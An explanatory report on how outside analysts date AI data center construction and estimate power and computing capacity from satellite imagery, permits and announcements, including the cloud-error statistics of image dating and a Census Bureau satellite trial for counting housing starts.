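# Satellite imagery and permit records as evidence of data center construction and computing capacity

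## What is being measured and who measures it

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest can now use as much electricity as a city. Data center owners publish little, so a handful of outside organisations estimate when construction started, when each building began to run, how much electrical power the site can use, and how much computing that power supports. They use satellite imagery, the permits that companies must file with governments, and company announcements.

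The secrecy begins when a data center is proposed. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 US states for *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). In most of them, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and worked with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide the developer's name. The Texas Tribune reports that at least 34 Texas counties have formally asked the state to make more information available.

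Official statistics don't fill the gap yet, so only estimates are available for now. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) announced a trial survey only in March 2026. It selected 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, and participation was voluntary (EIA 2026). On 27 November the agency proposed a yearly survey of data centers of 1 megawatt (MW) or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that 1,400 respondents would file and that the survey aims to replace estimates with figures for each facility. The proposal is open for comment until 26 January 2027.

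People who forecast AI progress care about these numbers because computing is a main input to that progress. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, measures a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the number format most large training runs use. xAI's Grok 4 trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a run two years later would need 25 times as much, or 2.5 million. Microsoft's planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin would hold about twice that, and the guide concludes that companies probably won't have to split training across several sites.

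That conclusion depends on when Fairwater opens. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast full operation by September 2027. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put completion in the second quarter of 2028. A half-finished Fairwater might still be big enough, but a forecaster has to estimate how much of it will be running, and when. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a ten-month error in the record site's opening date makes the forecast of the record wrong by a factor of two.

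### From bare ground to running computers

Large data centers are built in much the same order everywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning (testing the equipment and bringing it into service).

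The study follows these stages at a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before, in which each pixel spans 10 metres on the ground, already shows the site's outline and disturbed earth inside it. By spring 2025, higher-resolution images show a dark foundation layer, probably asphalt or waterproofing. By early summer, they show pale material on top of it, probably concrete slabs. Thin metal framing follows, and much of the roof is on by mid-November 2025.

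Khazna reported more progress than the satellite images show. In a press release of 21 April 2025, it described the "steel structures" as complete, but an image from 3 April shows foundations still unfinished at the eastern end. The 18-day gap leaves a little doubt about the discrepancy, though much less remains after the image of 22 August, which shows part of the eastern foundation still bare. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

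Satellite images cannot show work inside a building once the roof is on, and the slow part of construction may only be starting then. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius where the shell went up remarkably fast but the mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer. An analyst who assumed the data center was nearly finished when the roof was done would have estimated its completion date months too early.

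A large campus opens in stages. *Records*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, describes OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, on 24 March 2026. Two buildings were running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars beside them, which suggested that crews were still bringing them up to full operation. Building 5 had light construction activity, and building 6 had no chillers.

A date means little unless the reader knows which event it marks. Construction start is the first visible land clearing or building work. The first operational date is when, in analysts' judgment, a building starts drawing power for computing. Published construction times look contradictory partly because they cover the time between different events. Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of power at the sites it first tracked. The Federation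 of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning for most data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues count from the land purchase and warn that delivery can take more than four years.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data center halls and warehouses are both very large buildings with flat, usually pale roofs, but they differ in what surrounds them. The Federation of American Scientists treats a building as a probable warehouse if only trucks and loading areas line its edges. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies a modern AI data center by the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

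Cooling is the hardest to hide. A rack of current AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. Liquid running through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to a water circuit, and the water carries it out of the computer rooms. From there it has to get into the open air, usually in one of two ways:

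- Evaporative cooling towers expose warm water to outside air, and part of the water evaporates. They look like rectangular blocks with a few very large round fans on top. Those at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, have fans 5.5 metres across.
- Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils of refrigerant. They look like rows of long boxes with many small fans, 24 to a unit at Abilene. Counting those fans takes an image with a resolution of about 30 centimetres or better.

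The distinction matters because analysts convert the type, number and size of these units into an estimate of power.

Backup generators, usually diesel, run when the main supply fails. In imagery they appear as thin, pale rectangles in evenly spaced rows close to the hall. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top. Gas turbines that supply a site directly are bigger. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, they stand in rows facing the same way, each with a cylindrical exhaust stack that looks like a circle from overhead and a square grey air filter beside it. A substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power, is typically a flat grey lot with box-shaped transformers, steel frames and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside its own building.

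None of this is foolproof. A substation next to a data hall may serve the neighbours, and the power plants that supply the hall may be many kilometres away. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from imagery alone unless they already know roughly where to look. Epoch AI came close to this when it identified Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana, but news reports had already named the county.

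### IT power, facility power and peak PUE

A statement that a data center "has 300 megawatts" can mean at least two things. IT power is the electrical power that the AI servers, network equipment and storage can draw. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, which also includes cooling, power conversion losses and lighting. Facility power divided by IT power is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE).

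In its Abilene entry, for example, Epoch AI estimated 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power with two buildings running. The peak PUE is 288 ÷ 206, or about 1.4, so every 100 MW for computers comes with about 40 MW for everything else.

Companies more often publish ordinary PUE, which is the same ratio for energy used over a period such as a year. It tends to be lower than peak PUE because a site needs its full cooling only on the hottest days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. For peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest fleets of data centers) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a site. On those assumptions, a "one-gigawatt data center", if the gigawatt is facility power, has about 833 MW for its computers if a hyperscaler runs it and about 714 MW otherwise.

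Confusing facility power with IT power can make a project appear to shrink. Around the launch of its database, when it reported facility power, Epoch AI estimated that Fairwater would need 3.3 GW. Its November 2026 ranking uses IT power and gives the Wisconsin site 2.26 GW. The change of measure accounts for between half and nine tenths of the difference, depending on the assumed peak PUE.

Both measures describe capacity, the most power a site can draw. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance. Consumption and capacity are easily confused. The same page describes the largest site, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as "drawing 1,037 MW", but the institute's ranking presents that number as capacity.

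Converting megawatts to computing capacity adds another, less certain step. Epoch AI credits the two Abilene buildings with about 255,000 H100-equivalents, but that number depends on which chips are inside, and satellite images can't show them. The Federation of American Scientists cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that chip type, chip quantity and power consumption are all hard to extract from imagery. The Federation accepts the point about chips but defends imagery for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity, which seems right. The computing figure can be good where a company has disclosed its chips, but elsewhere it relies on a guess about what the owner was buying at the time.

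### Planned, permitted, installed and operating capacity

Even with the unit settled, four different quantities go by the name of capacity.

- Planned capacity is what a company intends to have when the site is finished.
- Permitted capacity is what a government or grid operator has authorised.
- Installed capacity is what the equipment physically on the site could support.
- Operating capacity is what the site can actually use for computing today.

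Which data center is the largest depends on whether operating or planned IT power is counted. New Carlisle has the most operating power, at 1,037 MW, with 1,925 MW planned. Fairwater in Wisconsin has the most planned power but is not among the five largest by operating power today.

Texas has the widest gap. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a queue of connection requests from large customers. Data centers make up over 87% of it, by Knuhtsen and colleagues' figures. In April, ERCOT (2026) reported 445.8 GW of requests for connection by 2033, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. About 321 GW of that was in the category "No Studies Submitted", which mostly means that ERCOT lacked the information to begin a review. ERCOT (2026) also counted 8.9 GW with approval to switch on by June and about 4 GW in use, based on the sum of each customer's highest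 draw that month.

Permitted capacity is a limit or an intention, so a company may also install less equipment than its permit allows. At Colossus, xAI had approval for 15 permanent gas turbines by July 2025, but the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an image from that October.

The developer of the Nebius campus in New Jersey promised 25 MW by July 2025, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Satellite images from September show chillers for only the first 25 MW being installed on the roof. In mid-December, while the second batch of chillers was still being installed, Knuhtsen and colleagues put the running capacity at roughly 25 MW, a quarter of what the developer had promised by the end of the year. They estimate that the full 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026, which they note is still very fast for the industry.

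Installed equipment may also be idle. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a drone survey of a data center called Vineland, shows that the cooling units on the roof of one building were uniformly cold in thermal images. Someone estimating capacity from a satellite photograph would have counted them.

Many arguments about whether the AI buildout is on schedule depend on these distinctions. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the 2026 claim that half of that year's new US capacity was late or cancelled arose largely because people mistook announcements for projects.

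### The trackers and their interests

Epoch AI runs the main open database. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes Epoch AI as a nonprofit, though it also sells custom research and advice. The database opened in November 2025 with 13 US sites and now covers 96, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. It concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power, uses a lower threshold outside the United States, and includes planned sites only after construction has begun. Epoch AI estimates that the database captures 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Each site has a public spreadsheet showing the calculations, so outsiders can identify any step they disagree with.

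The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organisation, has published a study but does not maintain a continuously updated database. A trained imagery analyst who had earlier helped annotate images for Epoch AI wrote the study, and GovAI, an AI governance research group, funded it. Because of the analyst's earlier work for Epoch AI, the study and Epoch AI's data are not quite independent evidence when they agree about a site.

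SemiAnalysis, the firm where Knuhtsen and colleagues work, sells its data to hyperscalers, chip and equipment makers, and investors. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 facilities through property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images, which software analyzes for signs of progress. Its coverage is far broader than Epoch AI's, but only subscribers can see the individual sites. The article on delays is partly an advertisement. It lists problems the firm spotted early and repeatedly refers readers to the paid product for the rest. These successes may well be real, but without the full list of past forecasts, a reader can't tell how often the firm was wrong.

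SynMax is a Houston company founded in 2021, according to Autonomy Global's *SynMax Joins Esri Partner Network*. Its *Vulcan · Power Infrastructure & Data Centers* offers weekly satellite and drone monitoring to power traders, utilities, grid planners and infrastructure investors. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) measures the time between land clearing, first structure and completion of construction for 138 US projects. SynMax's founder, Bill Perkins, also owns an energy hedge fund, Skylar Capital, according to Space Daily's *Planet Partners with SynMax to Provide Energy Intelligence and Monitor Dark Vessels*. Traders lose money on wrong dates, so SynMax has a good reason to get them right. But SynMax and SemiAnalysis both sell corrections to public announcements, and both would have little business if the announcements were reliable.

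## Free, frequent satellite images: dating the start of construction

To date the start of construction, an analyst looks through old images of a site for the last clear one that shows no work and the first clear one that does. Work began between those two dates. Epoch AI dates starts this way or from local permits. Because the analyst already knows where the data center was built, a ploughed field or a new farm track is less likely to be mistaken for construction than it would be in a search for unknown sites. Software can make the same comparison across many places at once, and the US Census Bureau has tested this.

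Frequent images are more useful than sharp ones for dating the start of construction, because clearing land for a large data center changes an area big enough to see at low resolution. The Federation of American Scientists gives the Ajman data center a footprint of 100,000 square metres. That area fills about 1,000 pixels in a free image with 10-metre pixels, which is plenty for noticing that sand has turned into a building site.

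### The satellites and their prices

The main free source is Sentinel-2, a set of satellites in the European Union's Copernicus programme that photograph land on a fixed schedule, without needing a request. The European Space Agency's *SENTINEL-2 MISSION GUIDE* gives a revisit interval of five days at the equator with two satellites and two to three days at middle latitudes. The strips they photograph overlap more towards the poles, and a site inside an overlap gets extra passes. Epoch AI's working figure is roughly one low-resolution image every three days.

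A third satellite, Sentinel-2A, which was due to retire, has added passes since March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Sentinel-2A extending operations to meet user needs* (2025), it adds a pass every 10 days over Europe but only every 20 days elsewhere. *Three Sentinel-2 satellites instead of two*, from the French laboratory CESBIO, gives the interval with all three as about three days or less. That fits Europe, where three satellites make three passes in 10 days. A site in Texas or the United Arab Emirates gets five passes in 20 days instead of four, so its average interval only falls from five days to four. ESA has promised images from Sentinel-2A until 31 December 2026 (*Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*), though Albani (2026), reporting for the agency in March, said it was considering an extension to the end of 2027.

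Images from the US Landsat satellites are also free but coarser than Sentinel-2's. Their resolution is 30 metres for most bands and 15 metres for the black-and-white one, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 each return every 16 days and fly eight days apart, so one of them passes over a site every eight days. Landsat can therefore fill gaps in the Sentinel-2 series. With Sentinel-2 passing every five days and Landsat every eight, a site gets about 13 passes in 40 days, or about one every three days.

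Planet, a commercial operator, has photographed nearly all land almost every day since 2017, with pixels 3 metres wide. It charges less for older images. On the plan with no fixed areas, Planet's *Monitoring Credits Overview* lists 450 credits per square kilometre for an image less than 18 hours old and 50 credits for one more than 30 days old. Images for dating a past construction start can therefore cost a ninth as much as images for detecting one as it happens.

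An analyst can spend even less by using the free images first. Suppose they narrow the start of construction to a 20-day gap. Planet may have an image for most of those days, and its free previews let the analyst discard the cloudy ones before paying. The analyst can then buy the middle image, check whether work has begun, and repeat with the half that contains the start. This finds the first day of visible work in at most five purchases.

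The sharpest images come from satellites that mostly photograph what customers order, a practice called tasking. Vantor (formerly Maxar) has 10 satellites that can revisit a place 15 times a day, and Airbus advertises daily revisits anywhere with its two Pléiades Neo satellites. Both sell images with 30-centimetre pixels. The archive contains far fewer images of most places than these revisit rates would allow, because the satellites only revisit that often when a customer pays for it. Vantor can collect about 3.5 million square kilometres a day at 30 centimetres, which is about 2% of the world's land. A data center site may therefore have no sharp image from the months just before construction started, and one can't be ordered afterwards. Epoch AI describes its high-resolution coverage as sporadic.

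| Source | Resolution | Revisit interval | Price per km² | What it can show at a building site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m (15 m in black and white) | 8 days | Free | Large clearings |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days, or 2–3 at middle latitudes | Free | Clearing, site outline, large buildings, roofs |
| Planet's daily images | 3 m | About 1 day | 50–450 credits | Also site roads and smaller structures |
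| Airbus Pléiades Neo | 30 cm | Daily, if ordered | $22.50 archive, $32.50 new | Also vehicles, generators, cooling fans |
| Vantor | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day, if ordered | $19–25.50 archive, $29–32.50 new | Also vehicles, generators, cooling fans |

The dollar prices come from two resellers, LandInfo (2026) and SkyWatch, through which Epoch AI buys most of its sharp images. SkyWatch's *Vantor* and *Airbus* pages give rates for June 2026. The price of a single image depends mostly on the minimum order. Both resellers charge $32.50 per square kilometre for a new 30-centimetre Airbus image, but SkyWatch's minimum is 5 square kilometres ($162.50) and LandInfo's is 100 ($3,250). SkyWatch's *Planet* page lists slightly blurrier 50-centimetre images at $10 per square kilometre from the archive and $12 new, with a minimum of 25 square kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists says a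 recent sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars and calls that prohibitive. It probably is for a small organisation that wants images of many sites on many dates, although the lowest prices are now well under that range.

The delay between taking a satellite image and publishing it is short. NASA gives four to six hours for the fastest Landsat products, Planet finishes processing within a day or two, and Vantor can send an image to the ground 15 minutes after taking it. The delay may matter to power traders, but it doesn't affect a construction start date, which is based on when the satellite took the image.

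The Federation of American Scientists uses "high resolution" for pixels smaller than a metre, while the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training session for community groups, uses it for Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels. The session provides scripts that download Sentinel-2 images of a chosen spot from two periods, in three to five minutes a run, so a resident with a laptop can do a basic version of this dating for free.

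Images with a resolution of ten metres can show that a site has changed, but often not what has changed. In the Sentinel-2 image of Ajman from 14 October 2024, a dark line runs inside the site's outline. It took a sharper image from 16 November to show that the line was the beginning of a paved road. Low resolution can also hide the first days of work. A crew with one excavator might dig for a week before the disturbed patch covers enough pixels to notice, so the true start can fall slightly before the last image that seems to show no work.

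### The error with clear skies

Suppose clear images arrive every *g* days, and work is equally likely to begin at any moment between two of them. An analyst who uses the date of the first image that shows work as the start date will be late by zero to *g* days, and by *g*/2 on average.

Using the midpoint of the gap instead removes this bias. The error is then equally likely to be anywhere from *g*/2 too early to *g*/2 too late. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is *g*/√12, or about 0.29*g*. With a clear image every five days, the first-seen date is 2.5 days late on average, and the midpoint's error has a standard deviation of 1.4 days.

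Epoch AI dates each milestone by the earliest evidence that a site has passed it, so its start dates should run slightly late. This alone would make construction times look too short. But end dates are usually late too, and if they depend on sporadic sharp images, they may be late by more than the start dates, making construction times look too long. Neither error matters much for construction times of one to 3.6 years.

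### The error with cloud

Cloud lengthens the gaps between usable images. Let *r* be the revisit interval and *c* the chance that cloud hides the site on any one pass, and assume for now that cloud cover is independent from pass to pass. A share 1 − *c* of passes is then clear, so the mean gap between clear images is *r*/(1 − *c*). For *r* = 5 days and *c* = 0.6, the mean gap is 12.5 days.

Putting 12.5 days into the formulas above understates the error. Long gaps cover more days than short ones, so construction is more likely to start during a long one. If gaps of 5 and 35 days alternate, for example, the mean gap is 20 days. But the 35-day gaps cover seven of every eight days, so the gap containing a randomly chosen start date averages about 31 days.

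The exact result follows from looking forwards and backwards from the day work begins:

1. The next pass comes *r*/2 days later, on average.
2. That pass may be cloudy. The average number of cloudy passes before a clear one is *c*/(1 − *c*), and each of them costs another *r* days.
3. The expected wait for a clear image is therefore *r*/2 + *rc*/(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *r*(1 + *c*)/(2(1 − *c*)).
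4. Looking back to the last clear image before the start gives the same expected time.
5. Adding the two gives the average length of the gap that contains the start: *r*(1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*).

For *r* = 5 and *c* = 0.6, the gap between clear images that contains the start of construction averages 20 days, compared with 12.5 days for all gaps, and the first-seen date is 10 days late on average. The error of the gap's midpoint has a standard deviation of *r*√(1/12 + *c*/(2(1 − *c*)²)), or 7.0 days. This is more than the 5.8 days (20/√12) for a fixed 20-day gap, because the gaps vary in length and the longest ones contribute the largest errors.

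The error grows quickly as the sky gets cloudier. With a pass every five days:

| Chance of cloud | Mean gap (days) | Average gap containing the start (days) | First-seen date late by (days) | Standard deviation of midpoint (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 12.5 | 20 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 45 | 22.5 | 15.9 |

In practice, cloudy passes tend to cluster, which lengthens the gaps between clear images. If a site has a 0.4 chance of cloud for half the year and 0.8 for the other half, the yearly average is still 0.6, but the gap that contains the start of construction averages about 28 days instead of 20, because the cloudy season lengthens the gap more than the clear season shortens it. (This ignores gaps that run across the change of season.) A project that breaks ground at the start of a rainy season could easily go unseen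 for a month and a half.

Persistent cloud also reduces the advantage of daily images. With *r* = 1 and *c* = 0.6, the formula gives an average gap of four days, but the true gap will be longer because the day after an overcast day is probably overcast too. Cloud can also keep whole images out of an archive. Until July 2023, Planet didn't publish images that its software couldn't match to known points on the ground, and it attributes about 95% of such failures to cloud. It now publishes them with a warning label. Fewer than 20% of its images worldwide have that label, and some of those show open water. That share doesn't measure how often a given site is hidden, because an image can match the ground well and still have cloud over the one square kilometre that matters.

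The Federation of American Scientists calls cloud a significant barrier over rainy regions but doesn't say how often it blocks the view. Anyone can measure *c* for a given site from the free archive, since the two satellites together pass every five days, or about 73 times a year. Looking at the site in each image is better than relying on the catalogue's cloud percentage, because a Sentinel-2 strip is 290 kilometres wide and a mostly cloudy image may be clear over the data center.

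An analyst can date a single site using the midpoint between the last image without work and the first one with it. The standard deviation of that estimate is the gap between the two dates divided by √12, so *c* isn't needed. The cloud formulas are for predicting how well the method will work across many sites, or for deciding whether to pay for daily images of a cloudy site.

Buyers of new high-resolution images can pay for a guaranteed lower limit on cloud. LandInfo's standard order for a new Vantor image costs $32.50 per square kilometre and allows up to 15% cloud; lowering the limit to 5% adds $20 per square kilometre. Cloud can also be removed by blending several images into one, which the Center for Progressive Reform's scripts can do. Blended images are useful for maps but bad for dating, because different parts may come from different days. If the software takes the median of each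 pixel, new clearing won't appear until more than half of the clear images show it. The separate images are therefore better for finding a start date.

### Radar

Radar satellites, such as Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work through cloud and at night. ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) set a six-day revisit interval for the current pair, Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D. ESA's *Time to say goodbye to Sentinel-1A* (2026) confirmed in June that the pair would continue operating after Sentinel-1A retired.

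On timing alone, radar narrows down the start of construction better than Sentinel-2 almost everywhere. Cloud doesn't block radar, so the gap between images that contains the start is always six days. Sentinel-2 takes an image every five days, but its average gap containing the start exceeds six days once the chance of cloud is above 1 in 11.

But that comparison assumes radar can detect the start of work as early as an ordinary image can, which is doubtful. A steel frame should stand out because its many flat surfaces and corners send a strong echo straight back. Freshly levelled soil is harder to detect, and rain or ploughing can also change a field's echo. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar only as a topic for future research, and the imagery Epoch AI describes in its methodology is mostly ordinary photographs, with some thermal images from drones. Radar is probably most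 useful for narrowing the range of possible dates within a long cloudy gap, after ordinary images have established what was built. It might also date steelwork better than clearing.

Sharp radar images are expensive. SkyWatch lists 25-centimetre-resolution archive images from Airbus's TerraSAR-X satellite at $206.93 per square kilometre. The minimum order costs about $3,060, and a new image costs twice as much.

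### What counts as the start

Even where clouds lengthen the gap between usable images, the choice of which event counts as the start can shift the date by more than that gap. Foundations can come months after the first clearing, and companies hold groundbreaking ceremonies when it suits them. "Breaking ground" usually means the first digging, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the term is subjective. Work can also pause after it starts, as Epoch AI reports happened in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Timing that phase from its first clearing rather than from the restart would include the idle months and make construction look much slower.

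Khazna's site in Ajman is a good test because it is surrounded by bare ground and many images of it are public. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024 already shows disturbed earth, so the Federation of American Scientists concludes that Khazna's announcement the next day was accurate. It was accurate in the sense that work had begun by then, but the image doesn't show when work began. The satellite happened to pass that day, and crews can't have marked out a whole site and begun a road in the preceding few hours, so work must have begun earlier.

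The previous image in the study, from 3 May 2024, shows white storage units and two fenced yards with building materials, vehicles and equipment, but no sign of the data center itself. The yards may have been early preparation for the data center, or they could have served a housing development under construction to the east.

If the yards don't count as the start of construction, the published images place it between 3 May and 14 October, a gap of 164 days. If every date in that gap is equally likely, the mean is 24 July and the standard deviation is 47 days. The free archive could narrow this much further, because Sentinel-2 should have passed about 32 times in between. The study didn't need those images because one was enough to check the announcement.

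If the yards do count, work began before May. Counting from the foundations gives a much later date. The table compares the possible start dates with December 2026, the completion date that Khazna gave in April 2025 for the "initial project phase".

| Event taken as the start | Date | Months to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced yards | 3 May 2024 or earlier | 31 or more |
| Disturbed ground inside the outline | 14 October 2024 or earlier | 26 or more |
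| Company announcement | 15 October 2024 | 26 |
| Foundation layer | 3 April 2025 or earlier | 20 or more |

The Federation of American Scientists calls the December 2026 target realistic, given its usual range of 18 to 30 months. Ajman falls inside that range when counted from the announcement and just outside it when counted from the yards. The two rows describe the same building and differ only in the starting event. A tracker that compares construction speeds across companies or countries needs to use the same event for all of them, and an analyst who combines dates from several trackers should check that they do.

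Khazna's original schedule has the same ambiguity. In October 2024 the company said that the site would be "operational by Q3 2025" and "completed within 15 months", but fifteen months from the announcement is January 2026. The two phrases may refer to different milestones. The company may instead have been counting from between April and June 2024, when the yards were already there, but this is only a guess.

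### The steel claim at Ajman

The same method can date later stages of construction, and even a sparse set of images can refute a claim. Khazna declared the "steel structures" complete on 21 April 2025, but the last free sharp image of the site, from 22 August, still shows bare foundation. The free sharp images come at irregular intervals. The one from 3 April was taken 138 days after the one before it, and the next three followed after gaps of 55, 13 and 73 days.

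Long gaps between images don't weaken this evidence. One clear image from any date after April is enough to show that the steel wasn't finished in April, provided that the steel is still missing in the image and no one took it down in the meantime. An analyst would need images from shortly before and after the steel was finished to estimate the completion date.

Khazna's meaning is less certain. The April update also mentioned an "initial project phase", so the company might have been describing only the steel for that phase. But the slabs beneath the metal framing first appear in the images from 28 May and 10 June, so either a frame completed in April was elsewhere on the site or the company's phrase referred to something other than the frame.

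The steel frame's actual completion date is much harder to determine. The next image in the study, taken by Sentinel-2 at 10-metre resolution on 13 November, shows much of the roof in place. If the frame was complete by then, it was finished during the 83 days after 22 August. The midpoint of that period is the beginning of October, and the standard deviation of the completion date is 24 days. More Sentinel-2 images would narrow down when the roof appeared, but at 10 metres they may not show the last pieces of steel going up.

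## Automated dating checked against field records

Two US government programmes have run large-scale tests of software that dates construction from successive images. The Census Bureau counted new houses from satellite images for 14 months and compared the monthly totals with its survey of builders, but it did not compare the dates of individual houses. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme on large buildings, including factories and warehouses, but had no field records to compare with.

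### The Census Bureau's housing trial

The US Census Bureau normally counts housing starts with its Survey of Construction. Field staff phone the builders of a sample of houses with permits each month until work begins, and visit the site if they can't reach the builder. *A Blended Data Approach to Measuring Monthly Housing Starts* (Czaplicki, Shevlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that replaced these interviews with satellite images in selected parts of Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas. The survey samples about one housing permit in 50, but an image shows every house in an area.

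The trial used new images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. The ideal day to photograph a month's starts would be the first of the next month. Cloud makes that unrealistic, so the satellites could take the images any time from the 25th of the month to the 5th of the next. The Bureau accepted images with up to 50% cloud. If the satellites couldn't get an acceptable image in that window, the area had no data for the month.

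Two neural networks then labelled every pixel. One identified the stage of construction, using three classes for ground without construction (land, vegetation and background) and five for building work (excavation, foundation, framing, unfinished roof and finished roof). The other identified the type of building, because early work on a shop looks much like early work on a house.

The stage network labelled 93% of pixels correctly in a test on 240 images, and the building-type network 89% in a test on 1,721. But a network can get most pixels right by doing well on the most common classes. Intersection over union, a stricter measure, divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to a class by the number that either the network or the human labellers assigned to it. Averaged over the classes, the stage network scored 0.84 and the building-type network only 0.54, so the stage of construction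 was much easier to recognise than the type of building.

Software grouped neighbouring pixels with the same label into patches, roughly one per building, and compared each patch with the previous month's. The U.S. Census Bureau's *West South-Central Division Single-Family Housing Starts Using Satellite Imagery Technical Documentation* lists the rules for interpreting each change. The main ones are:

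| Previous image | Current image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Land, vegetation or background | Excavation, foundation, framing or unfinished roof | Start |
| Land, vegetation or background | Finished roof | Start only if there is another start nearby |
| Excavation | Foundation, framing or unfinished roof | Work in progress |
| Foundation or framing | Land or vegetation | Labelling error |

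A roof that appears within a month is usually a false alarm. Trees can hide an existing house in summer, and the roof comes into view when the leaves fall. The Bureau still counted a roof that appeared this quickly if it was in the same 153-metre square as an ordinary start, because builders on a new estate sometimes finish a roof within a month.

Under these rules, a cleared lot still counts as "land", and construction of a house starts when digging begins. Data center trackers usually count from the first clearing, which happens earlier.

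### Corrections for cloud and uneven gaps

When cloud hid part of an area, the Bureau estimated the missing starts separately for each 153-metre square. If at least half of a square was visible, the Bureau divided the count by the visible share. For example, three starts in a square that was 75% visible became 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4. If less than half was visible, the Bureau used the larger of the current count and the count from the last month with data.

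The Bureau used the next clear image to correct its estimate. If it had estimated four starts in a hidden square for May, and the June image showed six new houses since the last clear view, it would record only two starts for June. The total would be right, but the split between May and June would be partly a guess.

The gap between images also varied, from 20 to 42 days, because each image could come from any day in the 11-day window. Czaplicki and colleagues give the example of images taken on 1 June and 4 July, which are 33 days apart. June has 30 days, so the Bureau multiplies the count by 30/33, and a count of 110 new houses becomes 100. If the next image comes on 1 August, 28 days later, the Bureau multiplies the July count by 31/28. The method assumes that builders start houses at the same rate every day, including weekends and holidays.

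This corrects the monthly total but does not show which of the 110 houses started in July. Each house could have been started at any time in the 33-day gap. Using the midpoint of that gap as the estimated start date gives a standard deviation of 9.5 days, by the formula for clear skies in the previous section. The standard deviation is 5.8 days for the shortest gap and 12.1 days for the longest, and higher still where cloud hid the site for a month or more.

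### How close the totals came

The published series runs from July 2024 to August 2025. Each monthly figure adds the satellite counts for the selected areas to survey estimates for the rest of the four states. Czaplicki and colleagues divided these blended totals by totals from the survey alone. The ratio ranged from 0.89 to 1.33 and averaged 1.02. The blended total fell inside the survey's 90% confidence interval in 11 of the 14 months (78.6%).

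That comparison used a new weighting method for the survey data on both sides, so only the satellite counts differed. Compared with the survey's normal method, the ratio ranged from 0.75 to 1.34 and averaged 1.06, with 10 of 14 months inside the interval.

An average ratio of 1.02 is good evidence against a large, consistent bias. It is weaker evidence that the satellite counts were accurate each month, because the blended and survey totals contain the same survey data for areas without images. If the satellite areas accounted for half of all starts, a 20% overcount there would raise the blended total by only 10%. Under the same assumption, in the worst month, when the blended total was 33% above the survey total, the excess in the satellite areas would have been 66%, though some of that could be sampling error in the survey.

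The comparison is even less useful for checking individual dates, because errors can cancel out in the monthly totals. If one house started in late June but was counted in July, and another started in early July but was counted in June, the totals for both months would still be correct.

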